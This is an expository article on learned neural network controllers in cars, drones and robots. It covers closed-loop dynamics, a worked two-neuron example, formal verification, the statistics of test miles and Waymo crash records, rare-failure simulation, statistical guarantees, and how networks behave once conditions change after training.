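# Predicting and verifying learned neural controllers in autonomous systems

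## Learned controllers, closed loops and what it means to verify them

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that turns sensor readings, or an estimate of a machine's state, into commands for that machine. Such networks steer cars, fly drones and move robots. Engineers have tried neural networks in control since the 1960s, as Everett (2021) recounts in *Neural Network Verification in Control*. Since then, hardware has improved, more training data has become available, and networks have become deeper and can now take in camera images directly.

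The *controller*, or *policy*, is the rule that produces the commands. The *plant* is the system that receives them, either the physical car or drone or the equations that represent it in a simulation or proof. People who write a controller by hand choose each rule and can explain its purpose. In a neural network controller, an automatic procedure sets the weights instead, adjusting them until the controller does well in the situations it meets in training. This leaves open why anyone should expect it to behave well in a new situation.

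### The loop

A racing drone programmed at Delft University of Technology is a small example of a learned controller in a closed loop. In April 2025 it beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain from camera to motors. The camera takes 90 images a second. One neural network finds the racing gates in each image, and ordinary geometry gives the drone's position from the corners of the gates. A filter combines that position with accelerometer and gyroscope readings to estimate the drone's state. A second network, with only three layers of 64 neurons, converts the estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. Each command moves the drone and changes the camera's view, so the next estimate depends on the last command.

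In symbols, the state x(t) is the list of numbers that fixes what the plant does next, such as position, velocity and orientation. The controller π gives a command π(x(t)), and the plant's equation f gives the next state from the present state and the command. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the two together as one map:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) = g(x(t))

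The map g is the *closed loop*. The system's behaviour from a given start comes from applying g repeatedly, so safety is a property of g, of which the network π is only one part. An error in a command also changes the network's next input. The network that won the drone time trial crashed twice in seven flights because of an error elsewhere in the loop. Hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer to its limit of 16 g, its readings became badly wrong, and the state estimate drifted from the real state. The network then computed commands from this wrong estimate. The team changed the filter but not the network, and the three remaining flights succeeded.

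Simulations can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop simulation replays a recorded drive, so the other cars move as they did in the recording, whatever the controller does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay. Waymo relies instead on closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to what the controlled car does.

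### How training sets the weights

In *imitation learning*, training adjusts the weights until the network reproduces an expert's commands in recorded situations. The expert is usually a human driver, but it can be an algorithm. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) describes networks that approximate a control law too slow to compute while the machine is running.

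According to *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026), most driving networks that go straight from sensors to driving decisions learn from human logs, so the quality and coverage of those logs limit what the networks learn. The closed loop makes this worse because a network's small errors can take the car towards the kerb, and the logs contain few examples of recovering from there, since human drivers seldom drift that way. An imitating network can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. In the "copycat problem", it learns to repeat its previous command because human drivers mostly repeat theirs.

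*Reinforcement learning* trains the controller in the loop from the start, nearly always in simulation, and adjusts its weights to raise a numerical reward or lower a penalty. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, trained a small steering network this way. Its inputs are the car's distance from the target path and the angle between the car and the path, and its output is the turn rate. The penalty for a run is the sum, over all time steps, of 100 times the squared distance error, 100,000 times the squared angle error and 100 times the squared steering command, plus a term for finishing far from the end of the path. The designers could specify how the car should drive only through this formula. A search program tried different sets of weights and repeatedly improved on those with low penalties.

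Many systems combine the methods. Wang turned recorded drives into interactive simulations, used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" with access to information a real car would lack, and then trained a camera-only network to imitate the teacher.

With either method, the weights reflect the *training distribution*, meaning the range and frequency of situations in training. A difference between those situations and the ones encountered in use is a *distribution shift*. Developers try to prepare for it by widening the range of training situations, but they can only include variations they have thought of. The Delft team, for example, randomly varied most of the simulated drone's physical parameters by 40 percent or more.

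### Controllers with and without memory

A *feedforward* network has no memory. The same input always produces the same command. A *recurrent* network carries a hidden state h from one time step to the next, so that for a sensor reading y(t)

h(t+1) = φ(h(t), y(t)) and u(t) = ψ(h(t), y(t)),

where u(t) is the command and training sets the weights in φ and ψ. Memory is useful whenever one reading is not enough. A single camera frame doesn't contain the speed of the car ahead, or the pedestrian who has just walked behind a parked van.

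Tuncali and colleagues point out that classical control has both kinds. The common PID controller, for instance, keeps a running sum of past errors. An engineer can interpret that sum, but Bonassi and colleagues note that the hidden states of a recurrent network generally have no physical meaning.

With a recurrent controller, the state of the closed loop is the pair (x, h), where x is the physical state and h is the controller's hidden state. Two cars in the same place, at the same speed and in the same traffic, can behave differently because their hidden states differ. A test that resets the hidden state before each run covers only one starting value of h, but a proof has to cover all the values that can occur.

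### Every weight visible, no short description

People often call neural networks opaque, or black boxes, and they remain hard to understand even when their weights are public. The weights of commercial driving systems are usually secret, but KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) released a camera-only driving network with 68 million parameters, together with the training recipe and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones. Anyone can read the parameters and compute the network's output for a given image, but nobody can tell from reading them how the car will behave at junctions in general.

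Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, treat understanding a network as a question of compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. There is no known short list of rules for playing Go well, and a network that plays it well has to hold a great deal of information that can't be reduced to such a list. In their view, most of what a trained network contains comes from the world, which is complicated. They expected networks to be easier to understand when the task is simple, such as the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns. Balancing a drone is probably closer to that reflex, and driving through a city from camera images closer to Go, so some neural controllers are much harder to understand than others.

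Their argument is a conjecture about describing everything the network does. A guarantee requires much less. For example, one can prove that a driving network's steering command never exceeds a limit without knowing how the network picks its route.

### Where trajectories end up

We can describe a closed loop by where its trajectories go, without describing the network. A *fixed point* is a state x* that the loop maps to itself, so g(x*) = x*. A hovering drone is at a fixed point. A fixed point is attracting if nearby trajectories approach it and unstable if small deviations from it grow. A *limit cycle* is an isolated repeating orbit, and it is attracting if nearby trajectories return to it. A limit cycle can be intended, like a steady walking gait, or unwanted, like a car's endless weaving from side to side in its lane. An *attractor* is any fixed point, cycle or larger set that nearby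 trajectories approach, and its *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states whose trajectories converge to it.

A made-up system with a single state variable is small enough to work through completely. Let x be the distance of a vehicle from the centre of its lane, in arbitrary units, and suppose that without steering the distance grows by a fifth at every step. The plant and the controller are

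x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − u(t), with u(t) = clip(0.7x(t), −1, 1).

The clip function returns 0.7x as long as that lies between −1 and 1, and the nearer limit otherwise, since real steering has a maximum. This controller is a neural network. A ReLU neuron (rectified linear unit) outputs its input when the input is positive and zero when it isn't, and two of them reproduce the clip exactly:

clip(z, −1, 1) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

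The network has seven parameters. Its fixed points satisfy x(t+1) = x(t), which gives clip(0.7x, −1, 1) = 0.2x. Each of the clip's three straight pieces gives one solution.

For |x| up to 1/0.7, about 1.43, the command is 0.7x. The only solution there is x = 0, and the loop reduces to x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so the distance halves at every step. For larger positive x the command saturates at 1, and 1 = 0.2x gives x = 5. By symmetry there is another fixed point at x = −5. Near 5 the loop obeys

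x(t+1) − 5 = 1.2(x(t) − 5),

so any deviation from 5 grows by a fifth per step and the fixed point is unstable. A vehicle that starts at 4.9 moves to 4.88, then 4.856, and after 20 steps it is inside the zone where the distance halves. A vehicle that starts at 5.1 moves to 5.12, then 5.144, and after 50 steps it is more than 900 units away.

The map g is increasing, so trajectories keep their order and none can jump over a fixed point. Every trajectory that starts between −5 and 5 therefore converges to 0, and every trajectory that starts below −5 or above 5 diverges. Limit cycles are also impossible because g is increasing. With two or more state variables, the boundary of a region of attraction is usually a curve or a surface, and an unstable fixed point is at most one point on it, so finding the fixed points is not enough to determine the boundary.

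Suppose test engineers run this loop a million times from starts between −2 and 2. Every run succeeds. Even from 2, the command saturates for only one step, and the state goes to 1.4, 0.7, 0.35 and so on. The results would be the same if the boundary were at 3 or if there were no boundary at all. The million passes give a statistical bound on the failure rate, but only for starts drawn in the same way.

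The boundary comes from the limit on the command, not from a flaw in the network. Past 5, the plant adds more than 1 to the distance at each step and the command can take away at most 1, so no controller with the same limit could do better. Stein (1989) warned control engineers about the general case in the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, and the printed version (Stein, 2003) gives the argument. If the commands of an unstable system are limited, some starts lie too far out for any command to turn the motion around, so the closed loop is stable only locally. Limits on how fast a command can change have the same effect. In simulations of the X-29, an unstable research aircraft, small pilot commands produced ordinary responses, but a command only slightly larger than the one that saturated the controls made the aircraft diverge. Neither the aircraft nor the theory involved neural networks, but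 a learned controller for an unstable plant has the same kind of boundary, and its designers may not know where it is.

Finding the edge was easy here because two neurons make only three pieces. Some versions of the Delft racing network have 192 ReLU neurons. Each is either on or off, which allows up to 2^192 combinations, or about 6 × 10^57, each with its own linear formula. Far fewer can actually occur, but still too many to check by hand. Checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

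### Specifications, tests and proofs

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do under stated conditions. "Drive safely" is too vague to be one. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a form that fits many tasks, consisting of a set of initial states, a goal set, a time limit and a set of unsafe states for each time step. The loop meets this *reach-avoid* specification if every trajectory from the initial set reaches the goal set within the time limit and none is ever in an unsafe state. The definition also allows a disturbance from a stated range at every step, and the specification must hold for all disturbances in that range.

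For the two-neuron loop, a specification could require that every run starting in [−2, 2] stays in that interval and comes within 0.1 of zero in five steps. *Testing* means running the loop from a finite number of starting points and checking each run. One failed run disproves the specification, but a successful run shows only that it holds from that starting point. *Formal verification* means proving that the specification holds for every case it covers. Here, because g is increasing and symmetric about zero, no run starting in the interval is ever farther from zero than the run from 2. That run goes to 1.4, 0.7, 0.35, 0.175 and then 0.0875, so the specification holds.

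Such shortcuts aren't available for larger loops, and verifiers work with the *reachable set*, which contains all the states the closed loop can enter from the initial set within the time limit. Li and colleagues explain that computing this set exactly is generally intractable, so programs compute an *over-approximation*, a set that is easier to compute and certain to contain the true one. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the real system can't reach any within the time limit. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may be able to reach them or they may be there only because of approximation error. Everett notes that this error also accumulates, since each step of the loop starts from the enlarged set produced by the previous step.

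It also matters whether a proof covers the network alone or the whole loop. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) separates work on the two. Specifications for the network concern its outputs, while those for the loop usually concern the states of the plant. "The command never exceeds 1" is true of the two-neuron network and easy to prove, but it does not show what happens to a vehicle that starts at 5.1.

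### Predictability, verification and trust

Writers on autonomous systems often confuse *predictability* (knowing what the system will do), *verification* (proving that it meets a specification) and *trust* (in the useful sense, relying on it for good reason).

The vehicle at 5.1 is perfectly predictable, but it leaves the road. Verification can also succeed where prediction fails. Tuncali and colleagues proved that their simulated car never leaves a safe region around its path, but they did not prove which route it takes inside that region. That is enough for many purposes, since a passenger needs the car to stay on the road and has little need to know its exact position in the lane.

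A proof covers only the equations that model a system, so trusting a controller takes more than a proof. Suppose the engineers assumed that the vehicle drifts by a factor of 1.2 per step, but the real factor is 1.3. The unstable fixed points then lie at about 3.33 and −3.33, so a start at 4, which is inside the boundary in the engineers' model, diverges even though the mathematics is correct. Trusting the controller also requires evidence that the equations fit the vehicle, that the specification captures what people care about, and that the vehicle will stay within the stated conditions.

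Checking a learned controller's outputs while it runs can also provide grounds for trust, without a proof about the network. Waymo holds that pure end-to-end driving networks risk failures that are hard to understand, and it adds a separate onboard system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Checking a path is probably easier than producing one, but the checker is itself partly learned, so its reliability also has to be justified.

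### Kinds of evidence

The evidence that people offer for a learned controller comes in four main kinds, which answer different questions.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Answer for the two-neuron loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test statistics | How often does the system fail in situations like the tested ones? | No failures from starts in [−2, 2] |
| Experiments under changed conditions | What happens when the starts, the plant or the sensors differ from those in training? | A start at 5.1 diverges; if the drift factor is 1.3, so does a start at 4 |
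| Formal proofs | Can any case in a stated set break the specification? | None in [−2, 2], given a drift factor of 1.2 |
| Analysis of the dynamics | Where do trajectories end up, and what separates those that recover from those that don't? | They go to 0 from anywhere between the unstable fixed points at −5 and 5 |

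## What test miles, test flights and simulation can establish

A series of successful tests puts an upper limit on how often a controller fails. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the other runs. Then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that brings this probability down to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

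The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A tester who always uses this rule sets the limit too low at most one time in twenty.

If the two-neuron loop succeeds from all 3,000 random starts between −2 and 2, the failure probability is at most 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This limit applies only to starts drawn the same way, so it doesn't cover the start at 5.1.

With few runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is nearly useless. Three flights succeeded after the Delft team changed its racing drone's filter, and 1 − 0.05^(1/3) is 0.63, so the count alone can't exclude a crash rate of 63 percent at 95 percent confidence. The team had better grounds for confidence because it had studied the accelerometer and knew why the drone had crashed.

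The rule also holds only if the runs are independent. The cars in a fleet share one network and its faults, so if a hundred of them meet the same unfamiliar roadworks, that is closer to one test than to a hundred.

### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper limit after one failure is 4.74/n.

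Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. After x deaths, the 95 percent interval extends about 1.96/√x times the estimated rate on either side. Narrowing that to 20 percent requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer fleet would need even more miles because it would have fewer deaths per mile.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles would be enough for a fleet that never injured anyone. But real fleets will injure people, and measuring an injury rate similar to the human one to within 20 percent takes about 125 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety on either injuries or deaths.

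### The same limit in flight software

Engineers had faced this problem in aircraft two decades earlier. A common requirement for critical flight systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

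In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated the test time for a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

They also considered two ways around this. The first is to run tests faster than real time, which helps if the system rarely receives new inputs. With one input a day and a tenth of a second to test each, testing takes only 1.32 years. But flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, and the Delft network computes 500 commands a second. The second is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six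 bugs. By extrapolation, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what a person should believe after seeing only successes. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

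t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, and we had no strong reason to trust it beforehand, the odds that it will run another 1,000 hours without one are even. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, we must either observe a billion such hours first or start with strong reasons to trust the system.

Neither paper is about neural networks, but both arguments treat the software as a black box, so they apply unchanged to a trained network. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to rule that out by testing was another long period without failures. This warning probably matters more for neural networks, because retraining can change every weight, while a programmer's repair may change only a few lines.

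### The record of a large fleet

Cars fail more often than aircraft and drive many more hours, so their statistics are more informative. Waymo publishes the longest record of any driverless fleet in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares this record with that of all human drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, including those who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It weights the human figures towards the places where its own cars drive most.

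| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on only about 3 crashes against an expected 58, as implied by the difference of 55 crashes and the reduction of 94.82 percent. The exact 95 percent interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85 and 99 percent if the benchmark is right. The count could also rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown when it can't obtain the police report in time.

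The improvement varies by type of crash. There were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96 percent fewer than the 404 expected. Front-to-rear crashes with injuries were only 48 percent fewer than expected; even a car that drives well can do little about the driver behind it. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same method at 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo, and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

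*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines reports of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised automated cars from 2021 to 2024. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers counted only crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95 percent interval of 0.25 to 0.40. These judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the cars.

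Both studies find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but they differ widely on how often humans crash. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes, which raises its benchmark by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from its weighting towards dense parts of the city. The choice of benchmark affects the estimated reduction in injury crashes there, which Waymo puts at 90 percent and the IIHS rates imply is 76 percent. For all crashes serious enough to report, IIHS found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco.

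Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo car, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This seems a good answer, and insurance claims support it. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues), a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims, which don't depend on passengers either, were 88 percent lower than for human drivers in general and 86 percent lower than for drivers of the newest cars.

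Other companies don't publish comparable mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage and covers every company that reports crashes. But a fleet with a favorable mix could still crash too often.

### Why a record counts for so much

A crash record reflects the whole system, including the cameras, the state estimate, the brakes, the staff who advise the car remotely, and the other people on the road. It doesn't depend on equations for the plant or an understanding of the network, so mistakes in either can't affect it. In the two-neuron example, a single test of the real vehicle starting at 4 would expose the engineers' wrong drift factor. The Delft drone's accelerometer problem also appeared in flight, and a proof about the network that assumed an accurate state estimate would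 have missed it.

The record also measures how often people get hurt, which is what most people want to know. For injuries on surface streets in the cities where Waymo now operates, the evidence is strong enough that no plausible correction to the benchmark would reverse the result.

The evidence is much weaker for deaths. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that number assumed no deaths and a national death rate that includes freeways. The IIHS data give a closer comparison. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, so they would have had about one in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied and about six in 271.3 million. If a fleet had only two in 271.3 million miles, the 95 percent upper limit on its expected number would be 6.3, so the difference could be luck. Waymo says it has not yet published a separate comparison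 of deaths because it has too few miles.

When the record is split by city, three cities have no Waymo crashes with serious injury or death. Waymo's reduction in such crashes is therefore 100 percent in those cities, but the 3/n rule again limits how low a crash rate the zero count can establish.

| City | Miles (millions) | 95% upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
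| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the cars are clearly better than the benchmark, and in Austin they only just are. In Atlanta, a fleet that matched the human average would have had a 15 percent chance of the same perfect record.

Predictions for a city where the cars have not yet driven must rely on results from other cities. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If a method has succeeded in all n of its independent trials, an observer who began with no opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Waymo's rate of injury crashes is below the human benchmark in all five of its cities, so the probability that it will be below the benchmark in a sixth is 6/7, or 86 percent. That is probably too low for another sunny city with wide streets. It is probably too high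 for a city with long winters, because the formula assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, and Waymo's present cities have no appreciable snow.

New software raises the same difficulty. Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions because each version alone has too few, so the pooled figure describes an average of past controllers. Earlier studies of the same programme found crash rates 64 and 55 percent below human ones, and Teoh and colleagues found a rate 68 percent below, while the technology and the operating area were changing. They find this stability somewhat reassuring. It is evidence that Waymo's process for approving new versions works, but it can't rule out a fault in the next version. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment before each release.

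### Searching for rare failures in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can test a new version before it reaches the road and repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like. Random simulation still obeys the 3/n rule, however, so it spends nearly all its time on uneventful runs. *Importance sampling* makes failures more frequent and then corrects for having done so. If situations x occur with probability density p(x), the program draws them from another density q(x) that favours trouble, and estimates the failure probability as

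P(failure) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail.

Each failure counts for less according to how much more often q produces it.

Suppose the starts of the two-neuron loop follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A run fails if it starts above 5 or below −5, which happens about once in 1.7 million runs. Plain simulation needs about 300 million runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 7.5 percent. If the program instead draws starts from a normal distribution centred on 5, half of the runs fail. A thousand runs then estimate the probability of failure on that side with the same precision, and doubling the estimate covers both sides by symmetry.

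This worked because the boundary was known to be at 5 and −5. A program that sampled only around 5 would report half the true probability, with a small standard error and no sign that anything was missing. Nobody knows where all of a driving network's failures are, so the program has to learn a good q from early runs, and it can miss a whole class of failures in the same way.

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable way a system can fail. A search program, often a reinforcement learner, chooses the disturbances at each step, such as gusts, sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalised for improbable disturbances, usually by the negative logarithm of their probability. Suppose gusts push the vehicle in the two-neuron example, again with standard deviation 1. Starting from the centre of the lane, a single gust of 5 carries it to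 the edge of the region of attraction. A gust of 2.95 followed by one of 2.46 does the same, because the saturated controller can't undo enough of the first before the second arrives. This pair is about 170 times as probable as a gust of 5 and a step with no gust. Engineers can learn more from that sequence than from another million successful runs, but they can't estimate how often failures happen from it.

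All these results depend on the simulator's accuracy. If the spread of starting points is really 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability in the example is almost ten times higher. If the drift factor is really 1.3 instead of 1.2, the boundary moves in to 3.33 and the probability is about 1,500 times higher. Small errors in the model matter most for rare events, which are what engineers use simulation to study.

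*TeraSim* (2025) shows how hard it is to interpret a simulated crash rate. Its developers ran the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic about 6,000 times. The simulated car crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate they used for comparison, even though the simulator gave the software perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding vehicles. The planner may be that bad, or the simulated drivers may be worse than real ones at avoiding a car that behaves oddly. The crash rate alone can't show which explanation is right, though replaying the individual crashes might. Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that the software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.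 The second figure in particular depends on how the reconstruction makes the other car move.

Drone testing has the same coverage problem. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues observe in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* that testing a mission in a finite set of simulated environments does not guarantee its safety in every environment the drone may encounter, even when engineers have fixed limits on the obstacles and no-fly zones.

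### Statistical guarantees for new inputs

Two methods from statistics give explicit guarantees about situations that a controller has not yet met. Neither needs a model of the plant.

*PAC-Bayes bounds* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allow engineers to train a controller and certify it on the same environments. The 3/n rule doesn't, because a network can simply fit the cases it trains on. The engineers first choose a probability distribution P₀ over controllers, for example over the weights of a network, without looking at the N environments. Training then produces a new distribution P. If each run has a cost between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of environments,

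average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution from P₀. A network that must change a lot to fit its training environments gets a weaker guarantee. Some training methods minimise the whole right-hand side of the bound, to look for controllers that perform well and that the bound can certify.

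Suppose a drone trains in 1,000 random obstacle courses, crashes in 5 percent of them, and ends with a divergence of 10. With δ = 0.05, the bound on its crash rate in new courses is 14.3 percent. This bound applies to the average crash rate of controllers drawn at random from P, and a single network may exceed it. If one finished network were tested on 1,000 new courses and never crashed, the bound on its crash rate would be 0.3 percent. PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore most useful when there are too few environments to set some aside for testing.

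*Conformal prediction* puts an error margin around a prediction. Suppose a car has a network that predicts where pedestrians will walk. Engineers run it on n recorded cases that it did not train on and note the error in each, such as the largest distance between the predicted and the real path. They sort the errors and take as their margin q the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next pedestrian then stays within q of the predicted path with probability at least 1 − α, and a car that keeps farther than q from that path avoids a collision with at least the same probability. The proof needs only the assumption that the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, so that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. The new error then has the same chance of landing in each position, however poor the network is. A poor network merely gives a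 wide margin.

The method can work with very little data, but the guarantee is then weak. For the Delft team's three flights after the repair, it gives a 75 percent chance that the largest state-estimation error on a fourth such flight will be no worse than the worst of the three. A 95 percent guarantee takes at least 19 cases, and a 99.9 percent guarantee takes at least 999. The probability is also an average over all cases, so if one pedestrian in twenty is a child, a 95 percent guarantee can hold even if the margin fails for every child.

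Both methods, like the 3/n rule, assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. In a closed loop, the controller itself can break this assumption. Pedestrians react to the car, so a car that keeps a new safety margin will cause different reactions from those in the recordings.

Some versions of the guarantees allow a limited distribution shift. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the shift is at most ε by this measure, each guarantee weakens by at most ε. A failure limit of 3/n becomes 3/n + ε, the PAC-Bayes bound rises by ε, and a conformal guarantee of 1 − α becomes 1 − α − ε.

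These corrections are valid but often too large to leave a useful guarantee. If one run in a hundred of the two-neuron loop starts at 5.1 instead of between −2 and 2, then ε is 0.01, and the limit on the failure rate after 3,000 successful runs rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. The real failure rate rises from zero to 1 percent, so the corrected limit is close to it. But engineers need a value for ε before the conditions change, and they can't estimate it from the 3,000 runs.

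## Experiments that change the conditions after training

Engineers can also change the conditions after training and count how often the controller fails. Many controllers do much worse than on familiar inputs, because training constrains a network's commands only in situations like those in the training data.

Suppose an expert keeps the vehicle in the two-neuron loop exactly in the centre of its lane, so every recorded state is x = 0 and every recorded command is 0. The two-neuron controller and a network that always outputs 0 both fit these data perfectly, so no test on the recorded data can distinguish them. If a bump then moves the vehicle by 0.01, the two-neuron controller halves the deviation at every step. Under the other network, the deviation grows by a fifth per step, and after 35 steps it exceeds 5, where no permitted command can bring the vehicle back.

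### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the initial weights. On average, the copies classified 75.9 percent of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on ordinary images barely helped predict which copies would do better on altered ones.

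The variation among the 50 copies matters more here than the drop in performance. The copies failed to different degrees, so chance in training determined how each would behave on the altered images, and the usual test could not reveal this behavior. If all the copies had failed equally, the likely cause would have been the data or the design.

Later experiments found similar differences between robot controllers, whose actions, unlike those of classifiers, affect their later inputs. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested 82 trained networks in 930 runs on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The networks had learned from 12 to 200 human demonstrations, and the tests took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. Cowling also measured how closely each network reproduced the commands in 25 demonstrations kept out of training.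 On this measure, four copies of a model called SmolVLA, all trained on the same 200 demonstrations, differed by about 1 percent. Each copy was then given ten runs on the robot, and the four moved the arm from its resting position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of them. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which reports the robot runs in more detail, describes two copies trained on the same 100 demonstrations. One succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and the other in none of 20. Ten runs per copy is a small sample, though, and for another model, ACT, the differences between copies were no larger than chance would produce.

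Diffusion Policy had the lowest error of any model but succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. Its error was low partly because Cowling scored it over fewer future steps than the other models. In 96 percent of its runs the arm never moved, and no comparison with demonstrations could detect that failure because the demonstrators always moved. The demonstrations began with a short idle period, and when the experimenters cut it from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70.

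Scores on recorded data still partly predict closed-loop performance. In Cowling's study, every model had lower error and succeeded more often when trained on more demonstrations. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on recorded drives and in interactive simulation, and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two scores, although some methods ranked differently in the two tests. Scores on recorded data can probably distinguish a good design from a poor one, but not two networks with nearly equal scores.

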